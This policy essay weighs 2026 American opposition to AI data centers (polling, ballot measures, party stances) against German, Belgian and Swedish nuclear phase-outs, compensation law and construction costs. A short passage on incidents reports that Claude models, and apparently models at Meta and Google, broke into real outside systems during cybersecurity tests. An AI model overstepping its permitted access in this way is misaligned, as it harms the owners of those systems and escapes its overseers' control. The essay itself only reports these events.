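| June | Ipsos, per Volcovici and Lange | In their community | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| June–July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | In their area | 61% | 14% | 81% |
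| July | Politico | Within three miles of home | 41% | 24% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from how many respondents gave neutral answers. Almost everyone in Gallup's survey took a side, whereas a quarter of Annenberg's summer respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center. Among people who took a side in early spring, Gallup found 72% opposed and Annenberg 70%, so the 22-point gap between the surveys shrinks to two. Timing also explains some of the disagreement, because opposition rose in both survey series that repeated their question.

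Neither point explains Milltown's result, and neither does distance, since people usually object more the closer a site is to them. In a Stockton University poll that the pollster Alex Lundry recounts in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Milltown oversampled five states with current projects, and Axios did not print its full question, so the sample or the wording could explain the result. Wording probably matters more when people know little about a subject. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults and found that a quarter had heard nothing about data centers and half had heard only a little.

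By autumn most polls showed a clear majority against data centers. NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of midterm voters opposed a data center in their community. Opinion on new data centers in general is less one-sided. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that in late August 51% of Americans called them bad for the country and 20% called them good.

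Milltown's question about a moratorium is more relevant to the prospects of a halt than its question about living near a data center. Respondents leaned slightly toward accepting a data center nearby, yet 49% supported a moratorium on new ones and only 16% opposed it. Supporting a moratorium commits a voter to little, and a moratorium can force companies to answer questions about prices and water. In 1990, Swiss voters similarly approved a moratorium on new nuclear plants but rejected a phase-out.

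### The ballots of 3 November 2026

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) lists 42 questions about data centers on the 3 November ballots, in 39 jurisdictions and eight states. Voters chose restriction every time, by between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%.

Of the 42 questions, 32 were binding. Voters passed all 26 binding proposals for bans, moratoria or conditions on developers, and rejected all six that would have permitted development or approved arrangements for a project. On the ten advisory questions, voters endorsed restrictions in three and declined to endorse data centers in seven. Restriction won whether it required a yes or a no vote, so a habit of voting no can't explain the results.

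Miklian matched 38 of the 39 jurisdictions to the 2024 presidential vote, and 29 of those 38 had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump took 77% of the two-party vote, 79.7% voted for restriction. So did 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, which Kamala Harris won with 64.7%.

The 39 jurisdictions are not representative of the country, because residents and local governments are more likely to put a question on the ballot where people already dislike a project. In February the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to force votes on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but Lundry writes that about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings. Ohio supplied about half of the questions, and Lundry's wider count comes to roughly 260,000 votes, a tiny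 fraction of the national electorate.

News reports confirm the pattern, but not that restriction won every vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, both count 41 measures in ten states, with one defeat for restriction. Lundry counts 47 measures, also with one defeat. The five that Miklian leaves out are probably the procedural rules in Lundry's list that never mention data centers. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, also counts 47, but for the whole year to 13 November.

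The defeat came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule that would have required an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, presents Harwood as the town that voted for data centers. That reads a lot into a vote on a review rule, but the result fits a pattern in Lundry's figures. Support for restriction averaged 79% in votes on a specific project, 71% in votes on bans above a size or power threshold, and 51% in votes on procedural rules. Voters support restriction most when they can picture the building. A legal limit on the compute used to train a model is much harder to picture, so the landslide votes against data centers are weak evidence of how voters would treat one.

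The towns that voted may not have been unusual, since their median vote for restriction was 77% and, in exit polls, 76% of midterm voters nationwide opposed a data center in their community. But all of these figures concern new construction. None of Miklian's categories of ballot questions covers closing an operating data center, and Ohio has more than 200 of those.

### Bills, corporate power and the models themselves

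A vote against a data center can express at least three different objections, and each would lead to a different policy.

Most opponents of data centers cite local effects. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Concern about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining answers. In late October, TrueDot.ai asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centers, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. Higher electricity bills came first with 23%, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid with 15% each. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts and found that resource use made up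 42.8% of the arguments against data centers, while secrecy and disputes over siting made up another 34.2%. Reddit users are not typical voters, but their objections rank in much the same order.

A second group objects to the companies and to what AI may do to work. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centers as a convenient proxy for arguments about billionaires, low taxes on technology firms and inequality. In Annenberg's survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to harm employment was 46 points higher than the share who expected it to help. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians who don't listen had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves.

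The third objection is that the models are dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be built, while 5% favored fast, unregulated development. When Annenberg asked a more neutral question, 68% of respondents and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Caution about the technology is popular, but few people mention it when they explain why they oppose a data center.

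Fear of AI may explain part of the opposition to data centers, but it doesn't explain why opposition has grown. Some observers think anger at AI in general drives the opposition, and Milltown's survey offers some support, because only 8% of the people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. But in Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between spring and summer, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Frequent users of AI were also much less likely than people who never used it to expect a negative impact (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% against 64%).

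That matters for anyone hoping to turn the movement into support for a halt. Resistance based on the local effects of data centers can survive as AI use spreads, since AI users object to data centers as much as anyone else. But companies can also respond without building less. They can pay for their own power plants, and President Trump has urged developers to pay host communities a "dividend". Local money has a mixed record in nuclear politics: Zwentendorf voted for its plant, but Italians repealed the payments to host communities. Voters who complain about their electricity bills may also be satisfied if the data center is built in another state, which would let frontier AI grow as before.

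Opponents could still unite, as the farmers and students did at Wyhl. Voters who dislike data centers for different reasons can all support a ban on new ones. They have much less reason to agree on limiting training runs, which would not address complaints about water or noise, or on withdrawing models that many of them use.

### Whether a party will carry the cause

Small parties do as badly in American elections as in British ones, so opponents of AI need the backing of one of the two large parties. The Democrats came closest to providing it in 2026. They won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and they won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included tough positions on data centers (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Politico found that candidates in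 the main contested races ran 579 advertisements mentioning data centers. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. A network of groups backed by the AI industry spent millions and achieved little (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

Estimates of how much AI and data centers influenced votes depend on how the survey question was asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% rated AI and data centers as a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, only 3% named data centers as their most important issue. TrueDot also split its sample at random. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". When it first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced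 them at all, only 33% reported any influence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republicans. If the party loses few votes over the issue, it has little reason to change its policy.

The winners also promised less than a halt to frontier AI. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Those are conditions for building data centers, and a company that met them could still train any model. Republicans have also moved to restrict data centers. Hinojosa's opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, had already told regulators in September to stop issuing data center permits.

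The Democrats of 2026 resemble Italy's Socialists after Chernobyl more than Germany's Greens, because they quickly adopted a popular cause that isn't their party's main purpose. Support from such a party can be enough, since the Socialists helped to end nuclear power in Italy within three years. But the Italian campaign was against nuclear power itself, while the Democrats' campaign is mostly about prices. In October, 46% of Americans didn't know where their own House candidate stood on data centers.

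### Incidents and resignations

Several events in 2026 could also have served as warning shots. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their own models. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

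These events had at most a modest effect on opinion about data centers. In Politico's series, opposition rose 13 points in the six months before July and nine points in the three months after. The pace was somewhat faster after July, but the election campaign also reached its height in those months. TrueDot's respondents, surveyed after all of these events, still worried more about their electricity bills than about harms from AI.

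Bad timing can't be the reason, because Germany's decisive state election came two weeks after Fukushima and Americans voted within two months of Anthropic's last disclosure. The AI incidents were harder to fear than Fukushima, which forced people from their homes in front of the world's cameras. An intrusion into a company's computers leaves nothing for most voters to see. News of the incidents also came largely from the companies, which explained what had gone wrong.

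Politicians had no ready answer either. In 2011, Germans could restore an earlier law phasing out nuclear power, but American voters alarmed by the incidents had no such law to restore. The party that might have gained from their alarm was campaigning on electricity prices, and banning a data center in Ohio would not have stopped a model from breaking into someone's network.

Chernobyl took many years to change German policy. The incidents of 2026 could also have a delayed effect if they lead a party to adopt limits on the AI models themselves.

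## The laws that closed reactors and the compensation they cost

Germany closed 17 reactors between 2011 and 2023 and, after a decade of lawsuits, paid their owners about 2.4 billion euros. Nearly all of that money made up for flaws in the 2011 phase-out law. The owners had already agreed in 2000 to a phase-out that let most of their reactors run for about 32 years. Without such an agreement, Sweden paid about half as much to close just two reactors. AI data centers are far younger than the reactors were, and nobody has negotiated a phase-out with their owners.

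### The agreement of June 2000

After winning office in 1998, the Social Democrats and Greens negotiated with the utilities rather than quickly passing a closure law and waiting to be sued. On 14 June 2000, officials initialed a deal with Veba, Viag, RWE and EnBW, which the environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) published as *Vereinbarung zwischen der Bundesregierung und den Energieversorgungsunternehmen* (2000). The companies did not endorse the phase-out, but said they respected the government's decision. Both sides expected that the deal would not lead to compensation claims between them.

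In return, the government promised to let the plants run undisturbed as long as they complied with nuclear law. It also promised not to discriminate against nuclear power, including through taxes.

The negotiators limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate instead of giving it a closing date. They took 32 years of commercial operation as a normal life and counted how much of it remained on 1 January 2000. They then multiplied that remaining time by the reactor's average annual output in its five best years of the 1990s, raised by 5.5%, mainly to allow for technical improvements.

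Remaining allowance = remaining years × average of the five best years × 1.055

A reactor's right to operate ended once it had produced its allowance. Owners could freely move allowances from older reactors to newer ones and from smaller to larger, so a company could close an uneconomic plant early and run a better one for longer. Moving an allowance to an older reactor needed the government's consent, unless the newer reactor closed at the same time.

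RWE's Mülheim-Kärlich reactor had stood idle for years while the company sued the state of Rhineland-Palatinate for damages. RWE dropped the suit and its license application, and received the right to generate 107.25 terawatt-hours (TWh) at its other plants. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor running without a break produces almost nine TWh a year.

Parliament wrote the allowances into the Atomic Energy Act in 2002. They totalled 2,623 TWh, according to the annex in Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*. Leaving out Mülheim-Kärlich, that was almost 15 years of the fleet's output at the assumed rate.

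### From an allowance to a closing date

EnBW's small Obrigheim reactor shows how the system worked. It started commercial operation in spring 1969, so its 32 years would have run out in 2001. The negotiators gave it until the end of 2002, which left it three years. Its output in its five best years of the 1990s averaged 2.746 TWh, based on World Nuclear Association figures. Adding 5.5% and multiplying by three gives 8.69 TWh, close to the 8.70 TWh set in the law.

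By the end of 2002 Obrigheim had produced 8.30 TWh and had about seven weeks of operation left. In September, four days after a federal election, EnBW had applied to transfer 15 TWh to Obrigheim from its newest reactor, Neckarwestheim 2. According to the anti-nuclear information service WISE, this would have kept the plant running until at least 2007, past the next election. EnBW's chairman said Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had agreed to five more years, the trade journal Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Greens wanted the plant closed before the next election, and the coalition allowed a transfer of only 5.5 TWh, from Philippsburg 1.

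| Period | Produced (TWh) | Allowance left at the end (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.66 | 6.04 |
| 2001 | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| 2002 | 2.84 | 0.40, or 5.90 with the transfer |
| 2003 | 2.45 | 3.45 |
| 2004 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| 1 January to 11 May 2005 | 0.86 | 0 |

Obrigheim shut down on 11 May 2005. EnBW's technical chief, Thomas Hartkopf, said that the plant could have kept running both technically and economically, but that the company respected the law (EnBW, *Obrigheim nuclear power station taken off the grid*, 2005). Obrigheim had gained more than two extra years through a transfer of only about nine months of assumed output from Philippsburg 1, a much larger reactor.

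The electricity allowances gave owners some control over when their reactors closed, so they could hold out for a friendlier government, which came in 2009. In December 2010 parliament raised every reactor's allowance by enough for eight more years of operation at those that had started by 1980 and 14 more at the others, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a summary by the waste regulator, BASE. After Fukushima, parliament returned to the 2002 allowances and, for the first time, also gave each reactor a closing date. A reactor had to stop by that date even if it had not used its whole allowance.

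### What the Constitutional Court decided in 2016

E.ON (the successor of Veba and Viag), RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law. The press reported that up to 19 billion euros was at stake, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear fallout* (2016). None of them contested the original decision to leave nuclear power, which they had accepted in 2000.

The main question was whether Germany had expropriated the companies, because the constitution requires compensation for expropriation. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that it had not, because the state expropriates only when it takes property and acquires it for itself or someone else. Germany had acquired nothing and had only restricted what owners could do with their plants, as it does when it bans the import of certain breeds of dog. A restriction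 of that kind needs compensation only in exceptional cases. The court also held that an operating license was not property, because it was a state permit that lifted a ban on a dangerous activity, and the companies had not earned it in the way that people earn a pension.

The judges gave parliament unusually wide freedom because nuclear power carried extreme risks. Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants, but the judges reasoned that society's tolerance for a high-risk technology is partly a political matter, so parliament could respond to an event that changed only public awareness.

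The companies lost completely on their largest claim. Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without compensating them because it was a political concession for which they had given nothing in return, and they had held it for only a few months.

The companies won on two smaller points. First, the 2002 allowances were meant to make up for the loss of unlimited operating rights, and the new dates kept RWE and Vattenfall from using all of theirs. In its press release, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the court noted that parliament could have avoided this by staggering the dates differently, without changing the final one. Second, the state owed some compensation for investments made between 8 December 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government suspended it, because the companies had been entitled to rely on a new act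 of parliament.

So the owners could rely on promises they had bargained for and on money they had spent because of a law in force, but not on hopes of future profit. An AI company whose data center had to close under similar rules could point to the money it had spent. It would have nothing like the promises of 2000, because no government has bargained with AI companies over how long they may operate.

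### A refund for a tax

The 2010 extension had come with a tax on nuclear fuel. The government withdrew the extension after Fukushima but kept the tax (World Nuclear News, *German high court rules nuclear fuel tax illegal*), and operators paid 6.285 billion euros between 2011 and 2016. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the tax void in its *Order of 13 April 2017*. The judges decided that it was not a consumption tax, as the government had classed it, and that the federal parliament had no power to create new kinds of tax.

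The state had to refund the whole tax. Energia.gr reported that E.ON wanted back 2.8 billion euros plus 450 million in interest, RWE 1.7 billion and EnBW 1.4 billion. The refund was more than two and a half times the compensation that Germany later paid for closing the reactors. The refund had nothing to do with the closures, but it is a warning to any government that hopes to drive out data centers with a special tax on compute, because a badly founded tax can cost the state more than closing them outright.

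### Vattenfall's two routes and the settlement of 2021

Vattenfall also used a legal option that its German competitors didn't have. In 2012 it took Germany to investor-state arbitration, where a foreign investor can claim damages from a state before a panel of arbitrators. It did so under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Arbitrators apply a different test from the Constitutional Court's. They can find an "indirect expropriation" where a state has destroyed an investment's value without acquiring anything, so a law that passes a national constitutional test can still lead to an award.

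Vattenfall claimed 4.7 billion euros from Germany over its nuclear phase-out, according to the UN trade body's case record (UNCTAD, *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*). By late 2020 Germany had spent about 21.7 million euros on lawyers, experts and fees in the case (Clean Energy Wire, *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out*).

In July 2018, parliament passed an amendment meant to repair the 2011 law. It let owners claim compensation for unused electricity only after a good-faith effort to sell their allowances to competitors at a reasonable price. Compensation would have covered at most two-thirds of the remaining electricity at Vattenfall's Brunsbüttel plant and half at Krümmel (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *A Battle on Two Fronts*, 2021). Vattenfall sued again, and in 2020 the court found that the amendment had never taken effect because the European Commission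 had not given the binding approval it required (*The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). Even if it had taken effect, it would not have fixed the 2011 law's fault. Its terms were unclear and could have cut owners' claims twice, though the judges did not object to the phase-out or its timetable, as Clean Energy Wire reported.

In March 2021 the German government and the four companies settled on compensation of 33.22 euros for each megawatt-hour that an owner could no longer produce, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. RWE had 25.9 TWh of its Mülheim-Kärlich allowance left, for which it received 860 million euros. Vattenfall received the full price for 35.3 TWh. It sold another 13 TWh at 13.92 euros per megawatt-hour to E.ON, which needed more allowance for its own reactors, and the state paid Vattenfall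 the difference.

| Company | Lost electricity (million euros) | Devalued investments (million euros) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | – | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | – | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | – | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

The state therefore paid for about 74 of the 2,623 TWh it had allocated, less than 3%. The companies dropped all their suits and promised to bring no new ones, and the arbitration ended in November without a ruling on who was right.

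Juan Carlos Boué, an arbitration lawyer, thinks Germany paid far too much. In *Vattenfall vs. Germany* (2021), he points out that investors usually inflate such claims wildly, so Vattenfall could hardly have hoped for more than 1.4 billion even if it had won. Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* quotes its chief executive, Anna Borg, calling the settlement a conservative reading of the German court decisions. RWE's terms suggest Borg is closer to right. RWE had no treaty claim but got the same price per megawatt-hour, so the arbitration probably added pressure to settle more than it raised the rate.

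European Union states have since become much less exposed to claims from one another's investors. RWE's similar claim for 1.4 billion euros over the Dutch ban on coal power ended after Germany's highest civil court found claims by EU investors against other EU states inadmissible under EU law (Mealey's, *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024)). This bar does not apply to investors from outside the EU.

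### Belgium's dates and Sweden's payments

Belgium's parliament passed a law in 2003 requiring each reactor to close at 40 years old. The first closures were due in 2015, which gave twelve years' notice, and the last in 2025.

The law's exception for security of supply was narrow. Article 9, in the text held by the FAO, let the government take measures if the electricity supply was in danger, but the government could not change the closure dates except in a case of force majeure, meaning an event beyond anyone's control. Nuclear Engineering International noted at the time that the bill did not define the term. Ministers who wanted to keep a reactor open needed a new act of parliament, and the courts could annul it. In March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled a ten-year extension for the Doel 1 and 2 reactors because nobody had carried out the environmental assessments that EU law requires.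 The judges let the reactors run for the time being because Belgium had too little other supply (ALTIUS's *Extension of Doel 1 and Doel 2 is illegitimate*). The dates bound successive governments until parliament removed them in 2025.

Sweden gave reactor owners the strongest protection. According to the Swedish government's *Godkännande av avtal om ersättning i samband med stängning av Barsebäcksverket* (2000), the 1997 closure law entitled them to compensation from the state. If the parties did not agree on terms, a court would set the amount using the principles for expropriation.

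The state used the law at Barsebäck, a two-reactor plant across the strait from Copenhagen. When the first reactor closed in 1999, its private owner, Sydkraft, received a 25.8% share in Ringhals, a larger nuclear plant owned by Vattenfall, and the state then compensated Vattenfall. Cision's press release *Barsebäck* put the total cost to the state at 5.9 billion kronor. More than half of that was for the extra expense of running the second reactor alone and looking after the closed one.

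The government then sought a German-style agreement on the remaining reactors. It broke off the talks after two years, partly over the assumed lifetime of each reactor (Nuclear Engineering International). In 2005 it closed the second Barsebäck reactor and compensated the owners for the twelve years left of a 40-year operating life. That cost 5.6 billion kronor, or 3.2 billion after subtracting the payments the state no longer had to make for running the reactor on its own, according to Modern Power Systems.

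World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1* converts the two compensation packages to 593 and 583 million euros. Sweden closed the two reactors when they were between 20 and 30 years old and paid compensation for their remaining years of operation. The German reactors had mostly used up their remaining years, because their owners had agreed to a limit on output and produced up to it.

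### What the owners of AI data centers could claim

The United States has most of the largest AI data centers, and American law makes a distinction similar to the German one. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when government takes private property for public use, so the government would have to pay for any AI chips it seized. The Supreme Court applied that rule to movable goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins that growers had to hand over.

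If the government instead ordered owners to stop using the chips, courts would usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). Owners seldom win under this test, in which courts weigh the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

Landowners have a stronger claim under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), where the court held that government must normally pay when a rule leaves land with no economic use. A closed AI data center would rarely qualify, since the building could house ordinary servers and a large grid connection is itself valuable. The chips might lose much of their value if nobody could use them for AI, but the court said in the same opinion that owners of commercial goods ought to know that a new regulation might make their goods worthless.

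The owners' best argument would be that they relied on government encouragement when they invested. Federal and state governments have offered data centers tax exemptions and faster permits, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was largely a call to build. German utilities won compensation for investments they made during the three months when parliament was encouraging them, and AI investors could point to years of encouragement. Their claim would be stronger if a government had made promises in a contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them.

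The doctrine of vested rights also limits local governments. In most states, a developer who has a valid permit and has spent substantial money in good faith may finish the building and open it even if the rules change later. A site that is already running can usually continue as a "nonconforming use" after a zoning change. Some states let towns end such a use after a grace period long enough for the owner to recover the investment, as towns have done with billboards and junkyards. This resembles the German approach on a smaller scale, and courts judge it in much the same way, by how much money the owner still has in the property and how much warning the owner had.

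In Germany, one company typically owned the plant, held the license and the allowance, and ran the reactor. AI sites often split these roles. Under the plan Meta announced in October 2025 for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project, lenders supply most of the money, and Meta rents the site on leases with a first term of only four years. Other companies borrow against their chips. If a government closed such a site, the loans would still be due, and the contracts would determine whether the tenant, the landlord or the lender lost the money. Each could sue, and negotiators would need consent from many more parties than took part in the 2000 negotiations.

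Foreign owners might also bring claims under investment treaties, but fewer than the Vattenfall case suggests. The Energy Charter Treaty covers energy, so it might protect a power plant attached to a data center but probably not the data center itself. The United States has treaties that allow such claims with South Korea and Singapore, but not with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, whose investors SoftBank and MGX have backed large American AI sites. The Canadian company TC Energy claimed about $15 billion after President Biden revoked the permit for its Keystone XL oil pipeline, but arbitrators dismissed the case in 2024 because the treaty it relied on had expired before the revocation. Countries that host American-owned data centers would have to check their own treaties with the United States. Poland's, for example, allows arbitration.

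Model weights are probably property, because the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). An order to hand the weights over would look like a seizure, while an order to stop offering the model would restrict its use. The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete models without paying them. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built from users' pictures without proper consent. That order was a remedy for breaking existing law, though, and a company that had broken none would have a better claim to compensation.

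### How age changes the bill

The difference in age matters more than any of these doctrines. A new 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about $7 billion before interest at the American prices given earlier. If its owner writes that off evenly over 40 years, $2.6 billion remains after 25 years and $1.4 billion after 32, the age Germany settled on. The reactors Germany closed had each cost less than $7 billion when they were built, and their owners had probably recovered the money sooner.

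Most 2025 estimates put the cost of an AI data center that draws the same 1,000 megawatts at $35 billion to $60 billion. Suppose one costs $40 billion, of which $25 billion goes to chips and servers that last five years and $15 billion to buildings and power equipment that last 20.

| Asset | Cost | Not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor after 25 of 40 years | $7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Reactor after 32 of 40 years | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
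| Data center after one year | $40 billion | $34 billion |
| Data center after five years, original chips | $40 billion | $11 billion |

A single data center built last year would therefore have about twelve times as much unrecovered cost as Germany paid in its whole settlement. These figures are rough, and unrecovered cost is not the legal measure of compensation. Sweden paid for lost production, and the German rate of 33.22 euros was negotiated. But an owner with $34 billion at stake will fight much harder than one with $1.4 billion, and a judge deciding whether a rule is proportionate will see a much heavier burden on the owner.

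The same arithmetic offers some hope to anyone who wants a rollback, because chips age about eight times as fast as reactors. If a government forbade data center owners to replace their chips, the sum at stake would fall by two-thirds in four years without closing any data centers. A comparable decline at a new reactor takes more than 25 years. Germany let its reactors use up roughly 80% of a 40-year life, which would be equivalent to four years for five-year chips.

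Transferable allowances would be harder to copy for AI. A terawatt-hour from a new reactor is the same as one from an old reactor, so the German transfers changed who produced the electricity without changing the total. AI chips improve with each generation, so if a government gave data centers electricity allowances, owners would use the allowances on their newest chips and get much more computing from the same amount of electricity. The government would have to set the allowances in computation instead, which is difficult to meter.

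The German companies also had other ways to generate power. EnBW prepared for Obrigheim's closure by modernizing one power station and bringing old units back at others, and its customers noticed nothing. Google and Microsoft could similarly give up some AI and remain large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement that ended their business, though they might sign one that limited its growth and also bound their competitors.

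### Closing without paying

There is a good argument that the public need not pay for any of this. Governments regularly make property worthless for the sake of safety and pay nothing. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), it let Virginia cut down privately owned cedars, without paying for them, because they carried a disease of apple trees. Even in *Lucas*, a victory for property owners, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the owner of a nuclear plant would be owed nothing if the government ordered the plant removed after finding that it stood on an earthquake fault.

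Governments can also give notice instead of compensation, even when a plant is nearly new. RWE opened its Eemshaven coal plant in the Netherlands in 2015, and four years later Dutch lawmakers banned coal power from 2030. In 2022 a court in The Hague refused RWE compensation, ruling that the company could have foreseen the ban and had years to adapt. RWE no longer had a treaty claim either, so it got nothing for a plant that will have burned coal for 15 years at most.

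Whether the government would have to pay depends largely on what danger it could prove. In Scalia's example, engineers can point to the earthquake fault under the reactor. The feared danger from frontier AI is a forecast about future systems, and a data center that trains frontier models today may later be used to answer customer questions. The Supreme Court warned in *Lucas* that a legislature can't avoid paying just by declaring a use harmful. German judges gave their legislature more leeway, accepting the Fukushima disaster as sufficient reason for the closures, but they were dealing with an industry that had been treated as dangerous since its first license.

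Long notice kept compensation low for most reactor closures, but an urgent danger from AI would not allow it. If the danger is not urgent, advocates of a rollback have a weaker safety argument for paying nothing. An AI accident could resolve this dilemma by making the danger concrete, and courts would then probably accept a quick closure with little compensation.

Short of that, governments could owe less compensation by acting before data centers are built. The German judges protected only the uses of property that public law already allowed when the owner acquired it. Reactor owners had always known they needed a license, whereas anyone in the United States may train an AI model without one. If new data centers needed permits for large-scale AI work, and those permits expired after, say, six years, lenders would plan to recover their money within that time. A government could then let a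 permit lapse without taking away anything it had promised. Owners of data centers that opened before the rule would keep their stronger claims to compensation, though their original chips would be worn out by about the time the first permits expired.

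## Stopping new construction without closing what exists

Although no national law forbade new reactors in the United States, no construction began between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Most working plants kept running, so the government had no phase-out to pay for. American campaigns against data centers have a similar aim, since nearly all their proposals concern buildings that don't exist yet.

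Utilities also cancelled more than half of the reactors they had already ordered, as Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Attempts at a revival went little better. The MIT Climate Portal (2026) counts more than 30 cancelled plans for new reactors since 2000 and only three completed reactors, one of them a project that dates from the 1970s.

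### Rules that changed during construction

In the 1970s, a utility needed two licenses for a reactor. It first obtained a construction permit, often with much of the design unfinished, and applied for an operating license years later. In between, the federal regulator could order changes to the plant, a practice called backfitting, so a construction permit did not guarantee that the plant could open as designed.

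The regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 study by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff. A 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also required a full environmental review for each reactor. It affected 88 reactors that were then in permitting, construction or licensing, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026).

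Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how changing rules disrupted building sites with up to 5,000 workers. If a new rule required a stronger pipe support, crews might have to remove finished work, which could disturb neighboring systems and delay other crews. Contractors couldn't set a fixed price for a design that kept changing, so utilities agreed to pay their costs plus a fee, which gave contractors little reason to economize. In a 1980 study, craft workers lost about eleven hours a week to missing materials and tools, eight to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost six to redoing work. At Diablo Canyon in California, a worker who found two parts in each other's way had to wait for an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and an approval before moving either, and this happened thousands of times.

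The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 led to another round of changes. Pielke cites data showing that reactors under construction at the time and finished afterward cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants at the median, excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

### What added years cost

A utility that borrows to build a reactor usually earns nothing from it until it opens, so interest piles up on everything spent so far. Take the 1,000-megawatt reactor priced earlier at $7 billion. Suppose the utility borrows an equal amount at the start of each year, pays 7% interest and repays nothing until the plant opens. If construction takes N years and costs C before interest, at an interest rate r, the debt on opening day is:

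Debt = (C ÷ N) × [(1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)ᴺ]

The utility borrows $1.4 billion a year for five years. By opening day, the first loan has grown to $1.96 billion and the last to $1.5 billion, and the five total $8.6 billion.

| Case | Cost before interest | Years | Interest rate | Debt at opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $7 billion | 5 | 7% | $8.6 billion |
| Five years late | $7 billion | 10 | 7% | $10.3 billion |
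| Five years late, with 50% more work | $10.5 billion | 10 | 7% | $15.5 billion |
| The same, with dearer money | $10.5 billion | 10 | 12% | $20.6 billion |

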